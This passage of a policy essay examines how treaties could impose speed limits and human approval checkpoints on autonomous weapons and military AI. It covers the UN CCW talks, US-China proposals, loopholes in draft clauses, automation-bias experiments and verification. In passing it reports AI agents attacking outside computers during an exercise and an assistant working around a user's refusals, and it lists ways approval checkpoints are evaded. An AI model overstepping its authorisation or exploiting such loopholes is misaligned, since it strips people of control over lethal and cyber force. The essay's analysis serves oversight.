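The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for limits on how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon operates. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), contains similar limits. It provides that states should restrict the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself, but it contains no figures.

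These limits exist mainly to protect civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. An officer who checks a valley for civilians at noon knows much less about who is there by three o'clock. Limiting how long the weapon operates keeps the strike close in time to the human judgement behind it, but the weapon can still fire within a millisecond of finding a target.

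A limit on the number of engagements could do more against a flash war. The UN talks don't cover cyber software, but the two cyber defences from the earlier example illustrate the effect. Suppose state A's software may disable only 50 servers before an officer has to renew its authority. Its first three responses take down 15, 18 and 17 servers, the last one cut short by the limit, and B's take down 12, 14 and 14. After six seconds A's software stops, B's software has nothing left to respond to, and the exchange ends. This works even if B has accepted no limit. The drawback for A is that if B's attack is real and continues, A's software can't respond until an officer renews its authority.

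In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for two further rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These remain military targets for as long as they exist, whereas a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may have returned to ordinary use by the time the weapon finds it.

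Commanders can object that a weapon on a timer may switch off in the middle of a battle, perhaps when jamming prevents anyone from renewing its permission. The usual answer is to plan for this by sending weapons on short, separate missions. That reduces their effectiveness somewhat, and CNAS found that military value is the most important factor in whether states want to restrain a weapon.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command and critical infrastructure

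In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the United States and China in *Advancing human control of military AI*, on the Brookings website. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes the proposals.

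Under Sisson's rule, only humans could launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. She argued that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had already shown that AI agents can attack outside computers during what was supposed to be an exercise.

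Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare. He asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each country could use the term to justify a different degree of autonomy.

The word "initiate" leaves a gap in Sisson's rule. An officer could approve an operation once, and the software could then spread through networks for weeks, choosing its own targets. On a strict reading, a human would have initiated each of those attacks. A tighter rule might require a new order whenever the software is about to enter a protected system.

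Attackers may also not know what they have broken into, because the same satellite link or power line can serve both a missile base and a city. If the promise protects critical infrastructure as well as nuclear command, an attacker unsure which it has reached would need a human order either way. But this broader promise would require both militaries to give up more, because in a war each would probably want to disrupt the other's power supply quickly.

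Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, in case one country mistakes the other's automatic cyber defence for an attack. A caller could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use the line in time. She points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Her criticism applies less to the rule about who may order an attack, since each side can follow it without speaking to the other.

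Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Firebreaks and delays

None of these proposals is built around a fixed delay, such as requiring a battery to wait 20 seconds. The closest to a circuit breaker is in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, which recommends that the nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems. The firebreaks would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The American price bands work similarly, since an exchange's computers reject a forbidden trade even if a trader's algorithm orders it.

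A price band relies on one public number, and escalation has no equivalent measure, so the designers of a firebreak would have to list the forbidden actions in advance. A state might fear that the firebreak would block a response it needed. If the firebreak applied only to actions started by software, a commander could still order them in person, and it would serve as a human checkpoint for a short list of dangerous actions.

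The Arms Control Association also wants states to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. A state that did not intend to retaliate within minutes could take hours to check a warning, much longer than any delay that limits on software could provide. However, a state is likely to give up these plans only if it is confident that its weapons would survive a first strike.

Existing law arguably already limits how fast an attack can proceed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a party can't excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure it deliberately created. On this view, attackers must take enough time to verify the target and assess the harm to civilians. But because these precautions exist to protect civilians, they would do little to slow a battle between two drone fleets far out at sea, where few civilians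 are at risk.

### What the UN experts agreed in September

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the expert group for "elements of an instrument", without saying whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026.

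The report defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the last day that the definition covers a weapon sent to look for tanks in general, because the weapon selects which tanks to attack. It does not cover a weapon sent to destroy a particular tank formation that an officer has picked out, because people have already chosen the targets.

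One dispute did concern time, over a proposed addition that would have exempted a weapon only if people determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". In another United Nations transcript, a delegate objected that what matters is who chooses the target, not when the attack happens. The addition could have denied the exemption to many ordinary guided missiles, such as the AMRAAM, which time the final attack themselves. The chair's explanation on the last day concerned only who chooses the targets.

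On human control, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, lists what the draft still contained that week:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is legal
- limits on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how often and on what scale
- a guarantee that the weapon cannot alter its own target or mission without a human
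- a way to switch the weapon off or make it harmless

Several of these limits take effect before the weapon is launched, which partly answers critics of human checkpoints. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that it is far too late for human control when an AI asks someone to approve a particular strike. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) makes a related point about the false report on the Chinese ship, where people were in the loop and still nearly acted on bad analysis.

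Russia, the United States and other delegations then weakened the draft by insisting on changes to provisions with wide support, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on duration and number of engagements among the cuts, so these may have survived in some form, but Austria complained that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

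The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted the word "human" attached to both, presumably because software can also control a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

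The drafts' provisions on time cover how long a weapon may operate and whether someone can switch it off "in a timely manner". They don't specify how quick "timely" is or set a minimum time for a person to think before an attack. If a swarm of drones finishes its attacks in 40 seconds and the operator needs a minute to notice a fault and send the signal, the signal comes too late to stop any of them.

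### Where the main states stand

Russia set out its position at a preparatory meeting a week after the experts had finished. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions because international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already applies. It calls human control important but says each state should decide on the forms and methods. Under that approach, Russia could call almost any arrangement human control, and a rival would have no agreed standard for challenging the claim.

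The United States did not support legally binding rules in November either, according to *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's summary of a Guardian report. In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

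China's position is less clear. At the preparatory meeting it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. China also argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, by which it probably means American export controls. Accounts of the November talks mostly blame Russia and the United States for the outcome, but under a consensus rule China may not have needed to object.

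In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, and that states needed a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". But the opponents include smaller powers as well as the largest ones. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names Israel as an opponent, and Turkey said in September that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

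### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to that proposal behind closed doors. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral.

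Early in the week a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening other delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, though its meaning seemed unclear. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

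The expert group has until 2028 to write this instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. Løvold thinks states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

States could write a treaty outside the convention. Russia and the United States could not veto it, but they would not have to join it either. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who warns that a ban can hardly count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises the assumption that states must choose between negotiating a binding treaty and doing nothing. But support for voluntary promises has fallen. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous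 Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit on military AI signed its declaration, while more than 60 had signed the previous summit's.

Even a binding version of the September elements would leave out much of what makes war faster. It would not cover cyber operations, and it would not cover software like Maven as long as a person approves each target the software suggests. It would also apply to each weapon separately, without addressing how rival systems interact.

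### Do limits hurt defenders most?

The title of The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) names probably the biggest political obstacle to such limits. The fear is strongest for a state that expects to be attacked, because requiring human approval on both sides can hurt the defender without hindering the attacker. An attacker chooses the moment, so its officers can take an hour to approve 20 targets and then launch 20 missiles together. Suppose the defenders detect the missiles 40 seconds before impact, and their only officer on duty must approve each interceptor launch separately, taking 30 seconds each time. The officer has time to approve only one launch, so at least 19 missiles get through.

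Proposed limits usually exempt defences against incoming missiles, but the UN experts' definition does not. The chair said they had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function, so an automatic missile defence can count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The proposed rules would nevertheless allow states to use one. The Red Cross lists missiles first among the objects that autonomous weapons may attack. Turkey said it understood the text to permit automatic self-protection within limits a human has already authorised.

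A tempo limit would need a more explicit exemption. If states exempted "defensive systems", a government could claim the exemption for almost anything, including a strike on a launcher that had not yet fired. Exempting only the interception of munitions already in flight would be safer, because interception doesn't start a loop of automated responses. The exemption should not cover fire at crewed aircraft, so a battery unable to tell an airliner from a missile would still have to wait for an officer's approval.

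This narrow exemption doesn't help every defender. An army facing an invasion may want drones that can finish an attack on a tank on their own after the enemy jams their radio link. The Red Cross limits would allow that in a defined area for a limited time, but requiring a person to approve every shot would not. The same army may want to hit a rocket launcher within seconds, before it drives away. Exempting that shot too would bring back the cycle of automatic fire across a border that a tempo limit is supposed to interrupt, so the defender would have to accept some loss.

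Ukraine has as much reason as any country to worry about such losses, yet LB.ua lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. This is some evidence that a country under attack can accept limits, but it isn't strong, because nobody yet knows what the protocol would contain and a state can favour talks to influence the exemptions.

In cyber operations, the limit could depend on whether software acts inside or outside a state's own networks. Software could block hostile traffic or disconnect an infected machine at home without approval, however fast it works, but a person would have to approve any action that disables the source in a foreign network, even if the software's owner calls this defence. Jiang's worry about misread responses mostly concerns actions in foreign networks. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so waiting for approval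 would also give the defender time to find out whose server it was about to disable.

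## How can a speed limit or human checkpoint be written so that it can be measured?

If a rule requires only that a person approve any attack on a foreign server, two states could follow it very differently. One might have an officer study each server for ten minutes, while the other has an officer approve a list of 500 with one click. The American price bands leave less room for such differences because they fix the percentages, the 15-second countdown and who declares a pause. Negotiators could fix times and quantities for weapons in the same way. It is harder to measure whether the person at a checkpoint exercises any judgment, though experiments suggest ways to test this.

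### Which actions count, and when the clock starts

A tempo limit first has to define the actions it covers. "Launching a missile" is too narrow because it leaves out a drone that does the same job, and "attack" may be too broad because it might include jamming a radio. Naming an effect and a place, such as firing at anything on the other party's territory, is safer. The limit also has to define what counts as one action, which could be a single shot, a single target or a whole operation.

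The clock should start and stop at events that a party can't easily shift. Radar detection of an object is a better start than the moment when software labels the object hostile, because the software's owner decides when that happens. A weapon's launch is a better stop than its impact. If a rule only forbade hitting a target within 60 seconds of detection, a drone could take off at once and spend the 60 seconds flying to the target.

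At a human checkpoint, the clock should start when the evidence appears on the officer's screen. If a rule instead requires 30 seconds between detection and launch, and the software takes 25 seconds to prepare its request, the state can comply while giving the officer only five seconds to decide.

### How many seconds?

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, proposes that US law require giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and extra time helps little after about seven.

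The evidence for this range is thin. One of the two studies ARI cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a machine's recommendation, which seems to conflict with a five-second minimum. ARI describes five seconds as the lower limit of what is possible, not a good amount of time. An officer who always took five seconds could approve 720 shots an hour, not far below the 1,000 decisions an hour that CSET gave as Maven's goal.

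In missile defence, the time available for a human checkpoint depends on the missile's distance and speed. A missile detected 20 kilometres away arrives after about 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and after 20 seconds if it flies at 1,000. A 30-second checkpoint is therefore possible against the slower missile, but the faster one would hit ten seconds before the officer had finished.

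Even against the slower missile, a 30-second approval leaves little time. The coastal battery from the first example launches its interceptor at second 35, when the missile is 9.5 kilometres away. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second meets it about seven seconds later. If the interceptor misses, the missile will arrive before an officer can complete a second approval. The rule should therefore say whether an approval covers one shot or every shot at the same target. If it covers every shot, the battery can fire again immediately.

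States can gain time by detecting missiles earlier. If radar detects the faster missile at 40 kilometres, the missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, so the battery can launch 35 seconds after detection and intercept it 2.5 kilometres away. But a rule that assumed such good radar would favour the richer state. Exempting the interception of munitions in flight avoids this problem.

In the earlier example of a nuclear warning, missiles will arrive after 30 minutes, and the leader sees the possible responses at minute 6. If crews need five minutes to carry out an order, the leader has until minute 25 to decide, which is 19 minutes. If a submarine close to the coast launches a missile that arrives in ten minutes, the same steps take 11 minutes, even with no time for the decision. A ten-minute minimum for the decision would fit the first case, but in the second it would force the leader to wait until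 after the missile had landed.

An attack on computers may have no arrival time from which to calculate how long officials have to decide. The American and Chinese experts whose proposals The Straits Times reported think that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Officials would need most of that time to find out what had happened. A clause on nuclear decisions could therefore require a second, independent source of warning.

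### Who approves, and what that person sees

An accident in Iraq in 2003 shows why a rule must say exactly what counts as approval. After an American Patriot battery had shot down a friendly Tornado jet, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. Later a tactical director ordered units to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The order automatically triggered an engagement, and the Patriot system shot down another friendly aircraft. According to ARI, the director either didn't know that the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. A person had taken the required step without anyone deciding to fire. An approval should therefore be a separate act that names a target and has no other function.

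The choice of officer matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to judge the machine's output and don't benefit from approving it. Everyone in an army benefits from winning, but a state could at least avoid giving the job to an officer whose career depends on the number of targets struck.

The officer also needs to see what the action will do. Software developers have had this problem with AI agents that work on their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. A military equivalent would be a screen that reads "engage track 4471" and leaves out that track 4471 is climbing along an airline route.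 A clause could require the screen to show the target, the evidence for and against the identification, who else is nearby and whether the action can be undone.

### What the system records, and what suspends the rule

The system should record when it detected the target, when the evidence appeared, what the screen showed, who decided and when the weapon launched. Without this record, even the party using the system could not tell whether it had complied. Whether a rival could trust the record is a separate problem.

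The record should also include refusals and what the software did after each one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, one interviewee described refusing several requests. The assistant then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A military rule should state that a refusal applies to the target, so that software denied permission for a missile strike can't send a drone to attack the same target.

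Most states will also want a way to suspend the rule. ARI would let operational commanders waive the five-second requirement if they notify Congress, and would exempt defences that must act without delay. To keep waivers from making the limit optional, two rivals could agree to notify each other of each waiver and to end it after an hour unless a commander renews it.

The rule must also cover lost communications. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its officer, the drone can either stop attacking or carry on alone. ARI regards jamming as the strongest military argument for autonomy, but notes that a person cannot call the weapon back once the link is lost. If the rule lapsed whenever the link failed, a party would have a reason to switch off its own radio.

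### Two sample clauses

A minimum delay for batteries that fire back across a border might read:

> An automated battery shall not fire at a target on the other party's territory until 60 seconds after its software has labelled that target as the source of an attack. This clause does not apply to the interception of munitions in flight.

A state could technically comply with this clause without delaying its fire. In peacetime, its software could label every known launcher across the border as the source of some earlier attack. When a shell arrived months later, the 60 seconds would already have passed and the battery could fire immediately. Starting the 60-second count when the radar detects the incoming shell would close this loophole.

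The clause would still allow the battery to wait 60 seconds and then fire at 100 launchers at once, because it requires a delay but doesn't limit the number of targets. It would also allow the software to send the coordinates to an armed drone, because it covers only batteries.

A checkpoint for cyber operations might read:

> Software shall not take any action that disables ten or more computers on the other party's territory until an officer has approved that action. No officer shall approve more than two actions a minute.

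The threshold of ten keeps trivial requests off the officer's screen. There is a good argument for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to human reviewers. It adds that Perplexity and Anthropic, two AI companies, see approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who get used to the requests start to approve them without scrutiny. But the threshold also creates one of at least four ways around the clause:

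- Batch approval: the software puts 5,000 computers into a single action, and the officer approves it once.
- Advance authorisation: on the first of the month, the officer approves action against "any computer that attacks us this month".
- Splitting: the software disables the 5,000 computers in 556 actions, none of which involves more than nine computers or needs approval.
- A person who always presses yes: at two a minute, an officer can approve 960 actions in an eight-hour shift without reading any of them.

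The limit of two actions a minute applies to each officer separately, so a state with 500 officers on duty could approve 1,000 actions a minute. A cap per officer protects each officer's attention, but limiting the overall tempo requires a cap for the whole force.

Tighter wording can deal with the first three methods:

> Software shall not disable more than nine computers on the other party's territory in any hour unless an officer has approved each further computer individually, within the previous ten minutes, after viewing the evidence for at least 30 seconds.

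Under this version, an officer who handles one computer at a time would need almost 42 hours to approve disabling 5,000. That delay would be a serious handicap for the defender if 5,000 hijacked computers were attacking a hospital network, though it could still block their traffic at home. The defender could also have its software slow the foreign computers almost to a halt and claim that it hadn't disabled them, so the drafters would need to define "disable" too.

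The ban on advance authorisation has some experimental support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for what an AI agent could do, and others approved its actions one by one. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, the advance rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 of the 94 had written rules, and the study did not involve weapons. Soldiers with months to plan might write better rules, and some limits, such as an area where a weapon may not fire, must be set in advance.

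### When is a checkpoint real?

No wording can stop an officer from always pressing yes. Case-by-case approval was unreliable in the same experiment, where participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions that appeared on their screens and stopped the rest. How well a trained officer would do is uncertain, but two related experiments have tested people on a simple military task.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and in most rounds they could change their answer. They also learned whether their adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

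Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often correct. Still, the results suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI can be more inclined to defer to it than people with none. A short introductory course may therefore not be enough to qualify an officer for a checkpoint.

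Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. After adjustment for differences such as AI background and practice scores, the predicted chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

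Military training may explain this difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They also faced no danger and had no commander waiting for an answer. The two groups were about equally likely not to follow correct advice, but Kahn and colleagues could not separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

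In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer at a real checkpoint usually sees the machine's recommendation first. A clause could require the officer to record her own identification before seeing the software's. This would take longer, and neither experiment tested whether it helps, but it would show when the officer had changed her mind.

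Studies of automation bias outside the military have had mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it had tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the others had used paid online workers with little reason to care about the result. Experienced officers at a checkpoint may therefore be less prone to the bias, but an expert who has already approved 300 requests that day may behave more like the online workers.

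It is also unclear how much extra time helps. ARI says that automation bias grows as decision times shrink. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that people under time pressure relied more on machines in some experiments and less in others. A longer minimum delay gives officers time to exercise judgement, but they may spend it waiting for the button to become active.

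The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether officers are judging each request. If the software is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer approves only two fewer requests than someone who approves them all without reading. A better test is to plant errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests. In an exercise, a state could mix ten false targets into the genuine ones and count how many the officer refuses. An officer who always approves would miss all ten. The score must also count genuine targets wrongly refused, because an officer could catch every false target by refusing everything.

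The same paper suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire. If an officer refuses 5% of requests in the first hour and none in the eighth, the shifts are probably too long. An enemy might try to tire officers deliberately. According to the Singapore Consensus, work by Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. In war, a few hundred cheap decoys might also wear officers down. An agreement could therefore set a minimum score for catching planted errors and require that officers be tested at the end of a shift and at a realistic pace. People who know they are being tested may still be more careful than usual.

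### Why "meaningful human control" is hard to measure

Meaningful human control requires information, time and authority, and time is the easiest of these to measure. A record can show what information was on the screen, but not whether the officer understood it. Authority is also hard to measure, because an officer may have the formal authority to refuse but know that nobody who refuses gets promoted.

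States disagree about when in the process a human must have control. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article by a supporter of a ban, describes definitions that range from a kill order given before deployment to a person's real-time involvement in selecting and killing each target. In its example, a walking robot is carrying explosives to a military outpost when the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. A strong definition would require someone to check the site just before the explosion. But commanders can do little to redirect many cruise missiles after launch, so states will insist on a definition that excludes those missiles.

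Many people and machines also share control. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) calls this "distributed agency". An engineer may set the level of certainty at which software reports a target, a commander may choose the area, and an officer may approve the strike. A clause about the officer does not restrict the engineer's choice, even though that choice may decide more cases.

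More human control also doesn't always make a system safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that pilots of the F/A-18, a US Navy jet, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer is more reliable. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows the level to differ between systems but is no easier to measure.

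Translation adds another difficulty. American and Chinese experts have written parallel glossaries of AI terms so that each side can see exactly what the other means. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. Such glossaries can reveal a disagreement about "control", but negotiators would still have to resolve it.

A numerical limit avoids much of this argument, because two governments can agree on 30 seconds without agreeing on what judgement is. A launch after 12 seconds breaks a 30-second minimum in either language. A fixed time is also a simple limit, like the "no gas" rule that CNAS counts among the more effective ones.

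However, armed forces may treat a minimum time as a target. An officer who needs four minutes for a doubtful case may come under pressure to decide in 30 seconds because the rule allows it. A minimum time can also leave the most important decision unregulated. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used to suggest targets in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a longer minimum time might have changed little, and a limit on the acceptable error rate would have been more relevant.

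An agreement could name meaningful human control as its purpose and set numerical requirements in its clauses. If a state's officers waited the required 30 seconds and then approved every error planted as a test, the state would have complied with the clauses, but its rival could use the test scores to argue that it had defeated their purpose.

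## How could each side check that the other is complying?

Test scores and approval times come from the computers of the state being checked, and that state could falsify them, so its rival will want evidence of its own. The rival can watch the other side's forces from outside, send inspectors, or ask for records that their owner cannot secretly change later. Each method can expose some violations, but even together they can't rule out all of them. They seem most useful for drones and least useful for cyber operations.

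### One line of code

In the coastal battery from the first example, the human checkpoint may depend on a single line of code that sets whether a shot needs an officer's approval. If a technician changes "yes" to "no", the battery keeps the same radar, launcher and crew but fires 30 seconds sooner. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) pointed out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that some weapons can already find, track and prioritise targets themselves. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

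Inspectors could ask to read the code that controls a missile-defence battery, but the code also shows how the battery recognises a missile, at what range, and which objects it ignores. A rival could use this to design a missile that the battery would ignore. The owner could also install a different version of the code after the inspectors left. For these reasons Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

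Older treaties could often rely on physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say there is no comparable test to show whether an AI model will make a disastrous decision.

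A tempo limit is easier to check than a rule that requires understanding the AI, because a clock can measure whether 30 seconds passed before a launch. The rival still has to trust the clock and know when it started.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

States could in principle end most suspicion of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they seldom do. In its model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would gain more by using the information to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

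Suppose state A needs at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation each year before it can rely on state B. If inspections become dangerous for B only when they give A an 80% chance, the two can settle on anything between 60% and 80%. If inspections that give a 40% chance already show A how to blind B's radars, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, so they cannot reach an agreement.

In the model, a state that could open itself to inspection without revealing anything else of military use could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, so mistrust alone does not prevent agreement. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem, that inspections can reveal too much, in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help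 overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor through espionage without inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They classified 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets about much else. They found almost no agreements covering technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons, and call this category a "dead zone". Military nuclear technology is also hard to tell apart from its civilian version, but it is isolated enough from other activities that states have accepted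 inspections.

To check a tempo limit, inspectors have to tell apart two settings of the same weapon, which look even more alike than a military and a civilian drone. But states can sometimes make a difference visible. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched space rockets and nuclear missiles from similar pads, so the United States wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Rivals might similarly put a delay into a separate part of the weapon that inspectors can see.

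Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for AI, states should try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. The drawback is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Tempo limits are already rules about behaviour, so they have this drawback too.

### Declarations and exercises

The simplest method is for each side to declare its systems and let the other watch some of them in use. Altmann recommends exchanging information about remotely controlled weapons, as European states have done for tanks and aircraft, and also inspecting bases and observing manoeuvres. For a tempo limit, each side could list its automated batteries and state the delay set on each. Observers could then fly a target drone towards one and time the response.

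An observed demonstration would show that the battery can work with the delay and that its crew has practised doing so. But the owner would know when observers were coming, so the demonstration wouldn't show how the battery is set on other days. Short-notice visits would help a little, though the crew could still change the setting before an inspector got from the gate to the battery.

Preparing for fast operation on a large scale is harder to conceal. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing in autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. Testing a battery without its required delay would be easier to hide, because engineers can do it in a computer simulation. Crews would still need some training for fast operation, and a soldier or engineer might talk about it. A false declaration is also useful evidence later, because a state that declared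 a 30-second delay cannot easily claim that it misunderstood the rule.

### Timing the other side's reactions

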